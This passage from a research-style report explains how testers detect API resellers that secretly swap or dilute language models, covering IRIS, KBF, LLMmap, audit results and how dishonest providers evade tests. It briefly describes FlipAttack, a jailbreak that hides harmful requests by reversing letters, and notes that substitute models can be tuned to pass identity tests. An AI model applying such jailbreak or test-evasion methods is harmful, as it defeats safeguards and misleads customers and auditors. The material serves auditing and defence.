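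ChatGPT's routers pick one model for each message. In a *chained* product, several models work on the same reply in turn. The Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot has a chained mode. Microsoft says that GPT writes a report and Claude then goes over it to improve its structure and completeness. According to a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), Claude also reviews the citations.

Routing and dilution look the same from outside, because in both a single model writes each reply. They differ in what the supplier promised. Sending easy questions to a small model is routing if the invented bank's supplier advertises "our best model for each question", but dilution if it advertises model A.

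### How routers choose

Routers mostly exist to save money without making the answers much worse. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) describes several designs. OpenRouter's Auto Router sorts each request into one of about 30 task types before it picks a model. Amazon Bedrock's router chooses between two models of one family, based on the predicted difference in quality between their answers. AutoMix, a research system, has a small model answer and check its own answer, then passes the question to a larger model if the answer looks unreliable.

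The same paper cites a test by Kassem and colleagues, who sent 800 benchmark questions through six commercial routers. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from any one benchmark to the same model, largely regardless of difficulty. So a tester who asked the bank's chatbot for 80 random numbers might reach the same small model 80 times and learn nothing about the model that answers mortgage questions. With a routed product, it makes sense to group the probes by topic and identify the model separately for each group.

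### How IRIS works

IRIS, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, tests an endpoint for substitution and dilution. Like the one-word fingerprints, it relies on models' uneven random choices, but it also estimates the share of requests sent to another model and tries to identify that model. The tester needs a trusted endpoint for the promised model and a library of likely substitutes.

The tester starts with six probes: a coin flip, a random digit, a number from 1 to 100, a string of 8 random bits, a string of 16 random bits, and a string of 8 random digits. In the commercial tests, the tester sent each probe to each known model 100 times, at temperature 1 and with no system prompt. As in FLIPS, a program measures statistical properties of each reply, here up to 179.

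For each probe, a classifier learns to estimate the probability that each known model wrote a given reply. The reply's score is the negative logarithm of the probability for the promised model, P:

s(y) = −ln Pr(P | y)

If the classifier gives the promised model a probability of 50%, the score is 0.69, and if it gives 1%, the score is 4.6. So a high score means the reply is unusual for the promised model.

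To check for full substitution, the tester averages the scores of a batch of replies and compares the average with those of batches from the trusted endpoint. To choose the batch size, the tester first runs a pilot on known models, measuring how often a batch from the promised model scores higher than one from a substitute, for batches of one to four replies. This ranking error falls by a roughly constant factor with each extra reply, so the tester can use the pilot to predict the error for larger batches. For example, if the error were 20% with one reply, 10% with two and 5% with three, it should fall below 1% with six.

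The tester uses a cautious estimate of that rate, picks the probe that needs the fewest replies, and fixes the number before sending anything to the suspect endpoint. This lets the customer see the cost in advance and stops anyone from querying until the result looks suspicious. On six sizes of Qwen3, the pilot's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. With an average of nine queries per pair of models, dividing the queries according to the pilot met the accuracy target for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got nine.

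### Counting "tells"

Averaging works less well for dilution, because most of the replies come from the promised model and hide the few that don't. So the tester looks at each reply separately, using the pilot data to set a threshold that only a small share of the promised model's replies exceed. Any reply above the threshold counts as a *tell*. One tell proves little, since the promised model produces some too, so the tester judges by how many there are.

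The number of tells also gives an estimate of ε, the substitute's share in the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. Let α be the share of tells among the promised model's replies, q the share among the substitute's, and f the share among the suspect endpoint's. Then f = (1 − ε)α + εq, which gives

ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

Suppose α is 0.02 and q is 0.62, and the tester finds 16 tells in 80 replies, so f is 0.20. The estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02) = 0.30, or about 30%. Without any substitution, the tester would have expected one or two tells. Even if α and q are exactly right, chance variation in 80 replies gives the estimate a 95% range of about 15% to 45%.

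If the substitute isn't in the library, the tester doesn't know q but can still calculate a minimum, because q can't be more than 1. Here the minimum is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%.

To name the substitute, the tester averages the classifier's probabilities over all 80 replies. The tester has already stored such an average for every known model, and looks for the mixture of stored averages closest to the suspect's average. The substitute with the largest share in that mixture is the best candidate. If the replies don't fit any known model well enough, the tester reports "unknown".

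This also works with more than one substitute. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in two models at 20% each, or three at 15% each, and took 200 replies, the least accurate of the estimated shares was typically off by 3 or 4 percentage points.

### Why small shares need many more queries

The table continues the example with q = 0.62 and shows roughly how many replies a tester needs for a 95% chance of detecting dilution. The last column allows a 5% false positive rate.

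| Share sent to the substitute | If α = 0 | If α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 30 |
| 10% | 47 | 150 |
| 5% | 96 | 400 |
| 1% | 482 | 7,000 |

When α is zero, one tell is enough to flag the endpoint, because the promised model never produces one. The chance of seeing no tells in m replies is (1 − εq)ᵐ, so halving ε roughly doubles the number of replies needed for the same chance of seeing a tell.

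When α is 0.02, a tester who flags an endpoint after a single tell would wrongly flag 80% of honest endpoints over 80 replies. The tester instead has to show that more than 2% of replies contain tells. Halving ε halves the excess over 2%, but random variation in the share of tells shrinks only with the square root of the number of replies. So when ε is small, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many replies.

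The tester can lower α by raising the threshold, as long as many of the substitute's replies still exceed it. But confirming that α is close to zero requires thousands of replies from the trusted endpoint.

### Results on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues tested dilution by mixing real replies from 17 models on OpenRouter. The table shows the results with 80 replies per audit.

| True share | Detected, substitute in library | Average estimate | Detected, substitute not in library | Average minimum |
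|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 32% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 61% | 14% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% | 78% | 20% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 91% | 34% |

At 30% dilution, removing the substitute from the library lowered detection only from 85% to 78%, because detection depends mostly on knowing the promised model. The removal had a larger effect on the estimate of the substitute's share. The estimated minimum averaged 20% when the true share was 30%.

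The estimates in the table are averages over many simulated audits. For individual pairs of models, those averages were off by about 4 percentage points, and a single audit can be much further off. In three live audits of 30% mixtures with a known substitute, the estimates were 26%, 30% and 43%.

The 85% figure also excludes 54 of the 272 possible pairs, because the substitute in those pairs produced too few extra tells. Many of them were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. This is a serious gap, because a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a supplier who wants to save money without customers noticing. Across all 272 pairs, the test reliably detected 30% dilution in only about half.

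The false positive rate averaged 1.7%, but it was above 5% for about one pair in 13 and 56% for the worst pair. In an outside test, *KBF* ran the released IRIS code on 16 honest endpoints, and it wrongly flagged four. With so few endpoints, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%, still well above 1.7%. *KBF* then added role prompts, different temperatures and sometimes retrieved documents, as a real product might. IRIS wrongly flagged 6 of 30 honest set-ups and caught 48 of 60 substitutions. These results may not show IRIS at its best, because *KBF* describes a competing method and pooled all six probes instead of choosing the best one.

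*KBF*'s own method asks obscure factual questions, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, to which the promised model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong. In simulations of dilution with two rounds of questions, the method reached 95% detection only when the substitute received at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. So it can't reliably detect small shares either.

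### When honest variation looks like dilution

Zhang and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open model. For Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek's chat model and Mistral Nemo, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart. The exception was a pair that served Llama at higher precision than the others. Replies from two hosts of Mistral Nemo were almost perfectly distinguishable, even though both advertised 8-bit weights.

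The researchers attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software, and these results don't show that any host swapped the model. But a reseller that honestly spreads its requests over several hosts could look as if it were diluting the model.

Settings can have a similar effect. The dilution test flagged a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort in the same model in 61% of audits, compared with 78% for a different base model and 8% for a small change in temperature.

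IRIS also assumes that the supplier sends requests to the substitute at random. A supplier might instead switch everyone to the cheaper model for an hour when its servers are busy. The researchers simulated this with GPT-4o-mini as the promised model and Llama-3.1-8B answering 30% of requests. Detection fell from 100% with independent routing to 77% when requests went to the same model in runs of about 16. The confidence interval for ε contained the true share 92% of the time with independent routing, but 35% with long runs. Spreading the probes over several days should reduce this problem.

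Routing by topic is harder to handle, because the estimate covers only requests like the ones the tester sent. If the bank's router sends requests for random digits to one model and questions about fees to another, ε doesn't apply to the fee questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest attaching the probe to a real request. The tester could ask the chatbot to begin with eight random digits and then explain the £12 fee, and send the same request to the trusted endpoint for comparison. But a chatbot with strict instructions might leave out the digits.

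### What a chain lets through

IRIS assumes that each reply came from a single model, though different replies may come from different models. When a product chains models, several may have contributed to the same sentence.

Suppose the bank rebuilds its chatbot. A router reads the question about the £12 fee and chooses a drafting model, which finds the reason for the fee and writes three paragraphs. A second model rewrites them as two friendly sentences in the bank's style, and a filter checks the result. A company may have honest reasons for the rewriting step, such as keeping the same tone across every model it uses, simplifying the English, or translating the answer.

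| What the user sees | Main source | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | The rewriting model | Phrases and structure left over from the draft |
| Facts and errors | The drafting model | Retrieved documents, or changes made in the rewriting |
| Refusals | The filter | Either of the two models |
| Delays | Every part | Busy servers and the network |

The router writes no text, so the user can notice it only through how it assigns questions to models, for example if answers about fees contain different kinds of mistakes from answers about mortgages.

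When one model drafts an answer and another rewrites it, a test based on wording might identify the rewriting model while a test based on facts identifies the drafting model. Both results could be correct. Such a disagreement is a reason to suspect a chain, though a derived model that has learned a new style could also cause it.

A delay before the first word can also suggest that one model is rewriting another's draft. The rewriting model usually needs the whole draft before it can start, so longer answers take longer to appear. A tester can check for this by asking for short and long answers and comparing the delays. If the delay grows with the length of the answer, the product is probably completing a text before showing any of it. That text could also be a reasoning model's hidden working, or a reply that a filter holds back until it is complete.

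### What experiments have tested

The best evidence on rewriting comes from Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models of different families, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had a language model paraphrase the answers. They measured how often a classifier could identify the model that wrote the original answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

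| Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 81.4% |
| Original, stripped of formatting, punctuation, capitals, and its opening and closing words | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, stripped in the same way | 55.9% |

Rewriting therefore leaves more evidence of the original model than one might expect. This seems to be partly because the paraphrases kept the structure of the originals. Accuracy based only on features such as length, layout and punctuation was 52.4% on the original answers and 48.1% on the paraphrases. A rewriting model that turns three paragraphs into two sentences would remove much more of that structure. The experiment also doesn't show how often a tester would name the rewriting model by mistake, because the task was always to name the original model.

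Factual answers should survive rewriting better than style does, since a rewriting model normally has to keep the figures. *KBF*'s method had no false alarms in the 30 honest set-ups with role prompts and retrieved documents, and it caught all 60 substitutions. But a single model wrote each answer in those tests, as in LLMmap's tests with retrieval and those of the combined method from Bhardwaj and Mishra. The bank's tester would also need obscure questions about banking, because the chatbot might refuse to discuss boiling points.

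Other researchers have tried to identify parts of a system that don't write text. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* that they could reliably identify the software and hardware running a model from its replies alone, using small rounding differences between systems.

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats the base model and the system prompt as separate targets. A "detective" model steers each conversation with an unknown chatbot, and the method tries to tell whether two conversations came from the same hidden configuration.

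*AgentTrace* (2026) tries to identify the model in a tool-using agent through the layers of software around it, such as the code that checks its commands and retries failed ones. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the method is to tell the agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool call, then watch how it repairs the resulting errors. *Say Shibboleth* itself is about identifying both the model and its *harness*, the software that turns a model into an agent.

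A tester learns less about the individual parts from timing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used patterns in encrypted traffic to distinguish ten deployed models, but most errors came from confusing two models with different designs. The researchers concluded that they were recognizing the whole serving system and not just the model. In a chain, the delays of several such systems would add up.

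None of these experiments separates two models that worked on the same reply. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a chain in which one agent prepares the question, the suspect model does the main reasoning and another agent writes the final response. It noted that no fingerprinting research had studied how one model's traits spread through such a system. There still appears to be no published experiment that identifies a product's router, drafting model, rewriting model and filter from its replies.

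An easy first experiment would be to pair each of eight drafting models with each of eight rewriting models and run the existing tests on all 64 combinations. This would show which model each test tends to identify, and how often it identifies one that isn't in the chain. Researchers could then try the tests on Microsoft's Researcher, since the company has said which model family does each job.

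## The audit of unofficial resellers of GPT-5 and Gemini

*Real Money, Fake Models* describes an audit of commercial resellers in which the researchers didn't know which model was answering, unlike in most of the experiments described so far. The audit used two of the methods explained above, LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, and is their fullest application to a real market.

Shadow APIs exist largely because many people can't buy GPT-5 or Gemini directly. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and some researchers elsewhere can't afford the official prices.

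To find the resellers, the researchers started with papers accepted in 2024 by two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code. The code for 92 of them used a language model through an online interface, and in 21 of those cases it called a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, which led them to more papers and more resellers, and repeated the search until they found no new addresses. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. About 80% of the researchers who used these services work at Chinese institutions, according to a Japanese news report by 山下 (2026), *ちまたの“格安GPT”、中身は偽物？*.

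The audit covered three services, which the paper labels A, E and H. All three were popular, open to the public, and sold all eight models under study, for a total of 24 endpoints. The tests ran between September and December 2025. E resells from more than 54 suppliers and openly marks some of its models as distilled or degraded. The researchers bought only the ones marked as official, so the results may make E look better than it is.

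### What the benchmarks showed

The largest gap between the official endpoints and the resellers was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% right through Google's endpoint and about 37% through each reseller. On a set of legal questions, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than Google's. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40.00 points lower through reseller A than through the official endpoint, and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points lower. Reseller E averaged only 2.64 points below the official endpoints on mathematics and science.

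Three separately run resellers lost oddly similar amounts on MedQA, between 46.51 and 47.21 points. If each had picked its own cheap substitute, the scores would probably have differed more. A common cause seems likelier, such as a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled the same way. LLMmap identified Gemini-2.5-flash correctly at all three, and the researchers conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut back to save money. Running Google's own endpoint with reasoning off would show whether its score also drops to about 37%.

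### Eleven failed identity checks

LLMmap compared each endpoint's replies with a library of 60 models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At three others, the closest match was the advertised model, but the replies were more than 1.25 times as far from that model's library entry as the official endpoint's replies.

The 11 failures are quite different from each other:

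| Closest match | Endpoints | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 4 | GPT-5 at A and E (GLM-4-9B), GPT-4o-mini at H (Qwen2.5-7B), DeepSeek-Chat at H (Gemma-2-9B) |
| An earlier version | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat at A |
| The version without reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner at A and H |
| A more expensive model | 4 | GPT-4o-mini at A (GPT-4o), GPT-5-mini at H (GPT-5), Gemini-2.0-flash at A and E (Gemini-2.5-flash) |

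The last row is hard to explain as fraud. H charged $2.18 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. A reseller that secretly served the larger model would lose money unless it could get GPT-5 far below the official price. LLMmap may have confused closely related models in some of these cases. The argument about losing money doesn't apply to A's Gemini-2.0-flash, because A charged seven times Google's price for it, enough to cover the official price of Gemini-2.5-flash.

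Model Equality Testing largely agreed with LLMmap. On the mathematics questions it rejected 11 endpoints, the same number that LLMmap had failed, and ten of these were the same endpoints. The methods disagreed only about two of E's endpoints. LLMmap alone failed Gemini-2.0-flash, and Model Equality Testing alone rejected DeepSeek-Chat, which LLMmap had matched correctly but at an unusually large distance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Model Equality Testing rejected 16 endpoints, including six that LLMmap had passed. All eight of A's endpoints were among the 16.

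Chance can't explain this much agreement, so most of the flagged endpoints did behave differently from the official ones. But hidden system prompts and changed settings can affect both tests, so two positive results are weaker evidence of a different model than they would be if the tests' errors were independent.

### How often the tests are wrong

To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own. Three served GPT-5, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner under their real names. The other three used the same names but served GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat.

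| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

If all 24 endpoints served the advertised models, LLMmap would flag 0.72 of them on average at a false positive rate of 3%. The chance of 11 or more flags would be about 3 in 100 billion. So if the 3% rate is right, some of the resellers' endpoints were not serving the advertised models.

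A flag on any single endpoint is less certain. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 endpoints don't serve the model they advertise. LLMmap would flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 900, so 95 of its 122 flags, or about 78%, would be correct. For Model Equality Testing, the figure would be about 66%.

These calculations depend on error rates from only three honest endpoints. The percentages are consistent with 100 decisions per endpoint and nine wrong flags out of 300. Repeated decisions show how much results vary for the same endpoint, but not how much honest endpoints differ from each other. If a third of honest resellers always failed the test because they add a system prompt, there would still be a 30% chance that three resellers picked at random included none of them. The researchers also set up the three endpoints themselves rather than testing honest resellers.

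Another study, *KBF*, reports a much higher rate, with LLMmap wrongly flagging 5 of 16 honest endpoints (31%). When the endpoints had various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, LLMmap wrongly flagged 19 of 30. At the 31% rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten.

| Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, if 1 endpoint in 10 is dishonest | Flags that are right, if half are dishonest |
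|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | 97% |
| 31% | 25% | 75% |

The 31% may not apply to the audit either, because it comes from researchers with a competing method who used a different set of models. In the audit, LLMmap matched all eight official endpoints correctly, which would happen only about 5% of the time if it wrongly flagged 31% of honest ones. But this was an easy test, because LLMmap's entries for those models also came from the official endpoints. Nobody has measured how often LLMmap wrongly flags honest resellers, but the rate is probably between zero and 31%.

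### Was GPT-5 really GLM?

The GPT-5 endpoints at A and E attracted the most attention because LLMmap matched both to GLM-4-9B, a free model with 9 billion parameters. If the matches are right, customers who paid for GPT-5, one of the best models available, got a model that can run on a good home computer.

The mathematics scores make it very unlikely that the two endpoints were running GLM-4-9B. They scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the researchers gave the same test to Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, it got 3.33% of the questions right. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that a substitute may resemble the advertised model on standard tests, but that would not explain such high AIME scores from a model this small.

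The match was also poor. The replies from A and E were 20.88 and 23.50 away from the GLM-4-9B entry. By comparison, the official GPT-5 endpoint was 13.14 from its own entry, and all eight official endpoints were within 20.01 of theirs. GLM-4-9B may only have been the least bad match in the library, which had no entry for GPT-4.1, or for GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, both among the 20 most used models on OpenRouter at the time.

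Model Equality Testing found that the answers from both endpoints, A and E, differed from the official GPT-5's on mathematics and on science. The endpoints may have run GPT-5 with a hidden prompt or less reasoning. In an earlier trial on the science questions, the tokens used through A and E were worth 38% and 36% as much as those used through the official endpoint, at OpenAI's prices, which would fit reduced reasoning. The endpoints may instead have run a strong model that wasn't in the library, or sent LLMmap's probes and the mathematics questions to different models. The best verdict on both is "not like the official GPT-5, model unknown".

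The evidence of substitution is stronger for H's GPT-4o-mini, which LLMmap matched to Qwen2.5-7B at a distance of 17.43. The official GPT-4o-mini was farther than that from its own LLMmap entry. Model Equality Testing rejected the endpoint as a match for the official model on both sets of questions. The endpoint also scored well below the official 14.44% in mathematics, as expected of Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't prove substitution, but they give a customer good reason to ask H for an explanation.

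### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* introduces Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, which uses obscure factual questions to avoid false alarms caused by prompts and settings. The questions must be hard enough that other models often answer differently, but if a fact is too obscure, the model guesses and gives a different answer each time. In a test with four models, each repeated its earlier answers to well-chosen questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

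The tester builds the set of questions through the official endpoint:

1. The official model proposes obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as the half-lives of drugs and the chromosome counts of species.
2. The tester asks it each question three times, once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7, and keeps the question only if the answers agree. For boiling points, they must be within 3°C.
3. A small, cheap model answers the same questions. The tester usually drops those on which it agrees with the official model.
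4. The tester asks the official model the remaining questions again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers.

Suppose 400 questions remain and the official model gives conflicting answers to 12 of them, or 3%. Its true rate could be somewhat higher, so the tester uses the upper 99% confidence bound, about 5.6%. The tester then puts the same 400 questions to the reseller and flags it if there are at least 31 mismatches, because an endpoint with a 5.6% mismatch rate would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

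The researchers tested this method on 16 models from eight families. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price range. It flagged none of the 16 honest controls, and none of 28 more in September 2026. With no errors in 44 controls, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. The controls also used the same hosting company as the original questions, so they were an easier test than an honest reseller would be.

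The method works less well when the substitute is better than the advertised model. It missed 13 of 85 such cases, mostly because stronger models got many of the same facts right as GPT-4.1-nano. That should rarely matter to a customer. The method also flagged none of nine hosts that served compressed versions of the right model. This avoids false accusations but doesn't help a buyer who paid for full precision. The questions can also go out of date. Six months after the first tests, answers from GLM-5's official endpoint differed from its earlier ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

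Preparing questions for six leading models cost $7.07. Each audit then cost at most $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested. Miao estimates that a cheaper test, with five multiple-choice probes and 250 requests, costs $0.003 to $0.048 per audit once the tester has stored the official model's answers, but changed settings can cause a false alarm.

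### Other measurements of the market

The KBF audit covered 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms and flagged 12. Ten of these were sold as Claude models, and none as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. One platform's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official answers 47.9% of the time, as one would expect from a different model. Two others disagreed only 8.2% and 9.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the official endpoint. A complete swap would usually cause a larger difference, so dilution or a changed setting is more plausible there.

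Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial services with 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events. Their tool, GateScope, classifies each reply by features such as correctness, length and number of reasoning steps. It recognized 97.09% of the official GPT-5's replies as GPT-5. Of the nine services that sold GPT-5, five scored 89% or more, and the other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A service at 48% might be sending half its requests to another model or adding a prompt that makes half of GPT-5's replies look unusual.

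Unlike LLMmap, GateScope can report that a model matches none of its known models. When Lin and colleagues tested it on five new models, it didn't identify any of them as a known one. They also checked the services' bills and found that most charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent study, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones often don't. Of 36 reseller-model pairs, 14 differed significantly from the official endpoint. A second round, 11 to 18 days later, covered 35 of the pairs. Nine of the 14 differed again, five no longer did, and two others differed for the first time. In that round, one reseller's GPT-6 Astra sometimes answered that the 2026 Super Bowl hadn't happened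 yet and sometimes answered correctly, which would fit a reseller that sends some requests to an older model.

Wu and colleagues also found signs of hidden prompts. For one question, the official endpoint reported 36 input tokens, while two resellers reported 4,416. Five resellers reported at least 4,200 extra tokens on some requests, and all five were among the six that the accuracy test flagged in both rounds. A long system prompt could explain the extra tokens, although the resellers could also have inflated the count. Such a prompt might also explain some of the wrong answers, since removing an instruction to refuse raised Claude Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 out of 40 in an early pilot. At the one reseller where the researchers could check the extra tokens against the account balance, the customer paid for them.

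LLMmap's false positive rate could be much higher than 3% in a market where many resellers add prompts.

The studies disagree about whether price is a useful warning. *Real Money, Fake Models* found no relationship between price and lost accuracy and concluded that paying more offers no protection, but the audit covered only 24 endpoints from three resellers and could easily have missed a relationship. Wu and colleagues flagged 7 of 10 cheap resellers and 2 of 10 that charged the official price or more, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. *KBF* offers the most direct comparison because seven platforms each sold the same Claude models at a low and a higher price. It flagged the cheap version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five platforms and the more expensive one on only one. A low price therefore seems to be a reason for suspicion, but a high price doesn't guarantee that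 the model is genuine.

*Real Money, Fake Models* flagged 46% of the endpoints it tested, *KBF* flagged 29%, and Wu and colleagues flagged 39% in their first round. None used a random sample, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole market. Parikh audited OpenRouter, which discloses the company hosting each model, and identified the advertised model at 92 of 96 endpoints. The assumption that one endpoint in ten is dishonest may therefore be too high for disclosed hosts and too low for cheap unofficial resellers.

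### The effect on published research

Researchers who use a shadow API usually report their results under the official model's name, which can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. FlipAttack, an attack on safety training, disguises a harmful request by reversing its letters. Its harmfulness score against Gemini-2.5-flash was 0.90 through Google's endpoint and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a team that used a reseller would have underestimated the danger. A different attack on GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI and 0.05 through reseller A, so a team that used that reseller would have overestimated it.

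The audit doesn't show how many of the 187 papers have wrong results, because it didn't repeat any of their experiments and tested only three of the 17 services. A reseller's address in a paper's public code doesn't prove that the published results came through that reseller. If 30% of the papers had to be redone, the researchers estimate a direct cost of $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for people's time. The damage to later work that relied on those papers could be much larger. By December 2025, papers linked to the most popular service alone had more than 5,900 citations.

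The researchers have been notifying the papers' authors privately and haven't published the list. That is fair to the authors, many of whom had no reason to suspect a problem, but it means readers can't tell which results to doubt. Four of the 17 services have since closed and can no longer be tested, so for papers that used them, the only remaining evidence is whatever replies the authors saved.

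## Dishonest providers: the limits of text-only tests and the alternative of verified computation

A reseller who swaps models on purpose has a reason to hide it, but most of the tests described so far were designed for providers who don't react to an audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked how well such tests work when the provider is trying to pass them.

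Their argument starts with the provider, which controls every reply and decides whether to return extra details such as log-probabilities. It can serve a close variant of the promised model, such as one stored at lower precision, whose replies hardly differ from the original's. It can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. And it may recognize a test, perhaps because the questions come from a public benchmark, and use the promised model only for those questions.

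### What Cai and colleagues tested

Most of their experiments used 8-bit versions of open models as the substitute:

| Test | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on replies | 8-bit version of the same model | 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model for its size or precision | 8-bit version of the same model | Right less than 5% of the time |
| Model Equality Testing | 8-bit versions of three small models | Detected less than 20% of the time |
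| Model Equality Testing | 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on a fifth of requests | Detected about 5% of the time, no better than chance |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B | 77.8% correct, against 78.2% for the original |

The classifiers had 10,000 training replies from each version of each model, so they probably didn't fail for lack of data. In earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and different-sized models from the same family with about 80%.

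Benchmarks also detect large swaps more easily than small ones. Llama-3-8B scored 62.8% on MMLU, far below the 70-billion-parameter version, but the 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored higher than the original on a set of graduate-level science questions. Even when a score is low, a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting could blame the score on that.

Honest providers also fail stricter comparisons, so these don't solve the problem. In 100 queries at temperature zero, replies from commercial endpoints never exactly matched replies from the researchers' own copies of the same models. A tester has to allow for this variation, and a quantized model may differ from the original no more than honest endpoints do.

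Tests that use log-probabilities are more sensitive than text-only tests, but four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't return log-probabilities. The researchers conclude that no software-only method lets users reliably detect model substitution by a determined provider.

That conclusion is well supported for close variants, but less so for swaps to a clearly different model, which they hardly tested. API-TAIL has since detected most such swaps even when they affected only a tenth of requests, although it usually did not flag endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights. Results for 8-bit versions also vary between studies. Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit storage in Llama-3 8B 79% of the time.

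Making a test more sensitive doesn't stop providers from recognizing it. Zhang and colleagues note research showing that a cheaper model can be made to pass known identity tests. So passing a published test is weak evidence of honesty if the provider had a reason to prepare for it. Failing one is still informative, since no provider would try to look dishonest.

### How testers can respond

One response is to use new or secret questions. The KBF method can generate a new set of obscure factual questions for each audit, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who keeps the verification material secret and examines only what users can see. This works against a provider that has prepared for particular questions. But each new set needs new reference replies, and the provider sees the questions once the tester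 sends them. The provider may also recognize a test from the type of question, such as one about boiling points sent to a bank's customer service assistant.

Questions that look like ordinary use are probably the better defence. The invented bank could send its customers' real questions from its usual account. A supplier that can't tell which requests are tests can't treat them differently, so its safest way to pass is to serve the promised model. But ordinary replies reveal less about the model. LLMmap needed about 30 everyday requests to match the accuracy it reached with three special probes.

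Combining several kinds of evidence also makes deception harder, because the provider has to get all of them right. If two independent tests each miss 40% of substitutions, only 16% will get past both. However, if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, flagging a provider that fails either test raises the rate to 9.75%. The tests may also not be independent, since one hidden system prompt can distort the results of both. And a quantized version of the claimed model has the right tokenizer, the right name and nearly the right knowledge, so it may pass any number of tests of those traits.

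Testing over a long period helps detect diversion that is rare or happens only at busy times. Suppose a monthly audit has a 30% chance of detecting the diversion. Over a year, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.7¹², or almost 99%. But with a 5% false positive rate, an honest supplier would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over the year, so the bank would need a stricter threshold for each audit. If the test can't distinguish the two models at all, repeating it won't help.

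Substitution is harder to detect when a provider replaces fewer replies, but it also saves the provider less. Suppose the promised model costs $10 per million tokens to run and the substitute costs $2. Replacing every reply saves 80%, but replacing a tenth of them saves only 8%, and the provider has to keep both models running. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same point about mixing models.

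This argument is much weaker for quantization, which saves money on every request and needs only one model. It also depends on the motive being money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) raises the possibility of an attacker who tampers with replies and may not care about the cost.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a record of the model's internal activity. The scheme is meant to ensure that a provider who cheats either gets caught or spends as much on computing as an honest one. But it requires the provider's cooperation, as do the methods below.

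### Trusted hardware

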